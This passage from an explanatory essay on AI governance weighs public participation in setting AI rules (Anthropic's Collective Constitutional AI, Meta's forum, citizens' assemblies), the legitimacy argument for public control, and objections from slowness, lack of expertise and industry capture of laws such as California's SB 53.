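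Gallup's question about speed also requires people to give up very little. It does not specify how much slower development would be or what people would miss as a result, and it refers to maintaining rules although the United States had hardly any federal ones. A harder question would be whether people would wait six weeks for a new model to cut the chance of a serious hidden flaw from 2% to 0.8%. Support for a policy can also shrink once a campaign against it begins. Close to nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun sales in national polls, but Maine voters rejected the idea in 2016 by about 52% to 48%.

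All four surveys are also more than a year old and came before the attack on Hugging Face. They are good evidence that the public doesn't want companies to check themselves, but poor evidence about which law people would support or how long a delay they would tolerate.

### When companies ask citizens

A poll records what people think before they have heard much about a subject. Several companies and governments have tried to involve people more deeply.

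| Project | Participants | What they did | Effect on a released system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's, about 34 votes each | One principle in the rules for Claude 3 |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, with Stanford University (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Discussed chatbots in small groups online | No clear change |
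| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI (2024) | 60 people chosen by lot | Met for three weekends | None; its report went to the government |
| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec (2025) | More than 1,000 people in many countries | Ranked chatbot answers and explained their choices | Some changes to the Model Spec |

Anthropic's project is the best documented because the researchers trained a model on the result. Anthropic normally gave its model a written list of principles, a "constitution", and trained it to judge its own answers by them. Participants suggested 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers turned the statements with broad support into a public constitution. It overlapped with the company's own by about half. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried them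 found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested.

This shows that the public can help set a model's rules of conduct without making the model worse. But Anthropic never released the version that did better on bias. By the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024, it had adopted one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities. In January 2026 it replaced its whole list of principles with a much longer document that its own staff had drafted.

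In all three company projects, the company chose the question, which was how a chatbot should behave, and decided which answers to use. Participants were not asked whether the company should release a particular model, how large a risk of catastrophe it may run, or whether auditors should be able to stop it. Ordinary people have as much at stake in those questions as engineers do, and their answers could be expensive for the company.

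Citizens can have more influence when a government agrees in advance to respond. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen at random spent five weekends on the country's abortion law between November 2016 and April 2017, hearing from doctors, lawyers and campaigners. They recommended a change that most politicians had avoided, and voters approved it in a referendum 13 months later. A similar assembly could recommend a limit on risk that applies to all AI models, but it could not review an individual model, because one or two newer ones would come out before it finished.

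### The argument from legitimacy

Supporters of public control would want it even if officials found no more flaws. Suppose a company's tests are excellent and its managers always accept exactly the risks that a wise public would. Supporters would still object that the people who bear the risk never had a say and could do nothing if the managers changed their minds. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the general point in *Republicanism* (1997) with the example of a slave who has a kind master. The slave may never suffer any interference, but is still not free, because the master can stop being kind at any time.

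Many everyday decisions, such as driving, put strangers at risk without giving them a vote. But drivers must follow speed limits and licensing rules that elected governments made and can change, and a pedestrian who thinks a speed limit is too high can campaign to lower it. Few such rules apply to frontier AI, and most people who object to an AI company's decisions are not its customers or shareholders.

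Nuclear power is a precedent for letting a public body decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted safety goals for power stations. One was that the risk of an accident at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying suddenly in an accident, or about one chance in two million a year. Engineers could then calculate whether a plant met the goal, but they did not choose it. AI auditors mostly have no comparable number to check systems against.

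If everyone who bears a risk deserves a say in it, a vote in one country is not enough, because an AI-assisted attack or epidemic would not stop at the border. An American law would give Americans control over a danger they share with people in Kenya or Peru. That would still be better than control by a few boards of directors, though it might make little difference to people abroad. A fair procedure also does not guarantee a cautious result, since voters who want cheaper medicine or fear China may accept more danger than auditors would.

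### Slow, uninformed or captured

Public rules can take more than five years to put in place, which is too slow to regulate individual AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so lawmakers had to add them during the legislative process. The AI Office could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The nuclear safety goals came seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island that prompted them.

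Much of that time goes into creating an authority, though, and the authority can work faster once it exists. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are asked to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Updating such a code is much quicker than passing a law. Ziosi's co-authors and advisers see another risk in moving early, because a government may lock in a rule that doesn't work. They defend California's law partly as a way to collect evidence for better rules later, which is reasonable if the evidence comes before the harm.

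Lack of technical knowledge is a stronger objection to some kinds of public control than to others. Few legislators or citizens could tell whether a test for sabotage is well designed, and a parliament that tried to settle such questions would probably do it badly. But a legislature can hire experts, as it does for aircraft and medicines. It also doesn't need to understand a neural network to decide who pays when one causes damage, just as the citizens in the Irish assembly deliberated without being doctors.

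The danger of capture is harder to answer, because the companies with the most to lose from a rule also have the most money to spend on influencing it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. The law does not require the yearly outside audits included in its predecessor, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also reduced the number of employees the law protects if they report a danger. That change hurt outside oversight, because many of the known failures came to light through staff.

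Companies' owners and managers also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million pledged by backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, who was running for Congress. Brockman signed the White House accord for OpenAI a year later. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group on the other side, but it too is a company paying to influence the rules it will have to follow.

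Experts also move between AI companies and government. Ziosi lists 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment's guide to carrying out SB 53. By the time it appeared, one of them worked for Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives companies' incident reports, and a member of the advisory group had moved to OpenAI. These moves don't mean that their advice was bad, and a government that refused to hire anyone with such connections would have few people who understood the subject. Disclosure rules and waiting periods between jobs can limit conflicts of interest without excluding these experts.

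Even a partly captured regulator may be better than a company that answers only to itself, because voters, courts and journalists can put pressure on the regulator. It can also be worse, because people may relax when they hear that the government has tested a model, as investors did when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts. If officials see only what the companies choose to show them and publish nothing, their approval can make the public less careful without making the model any safer.
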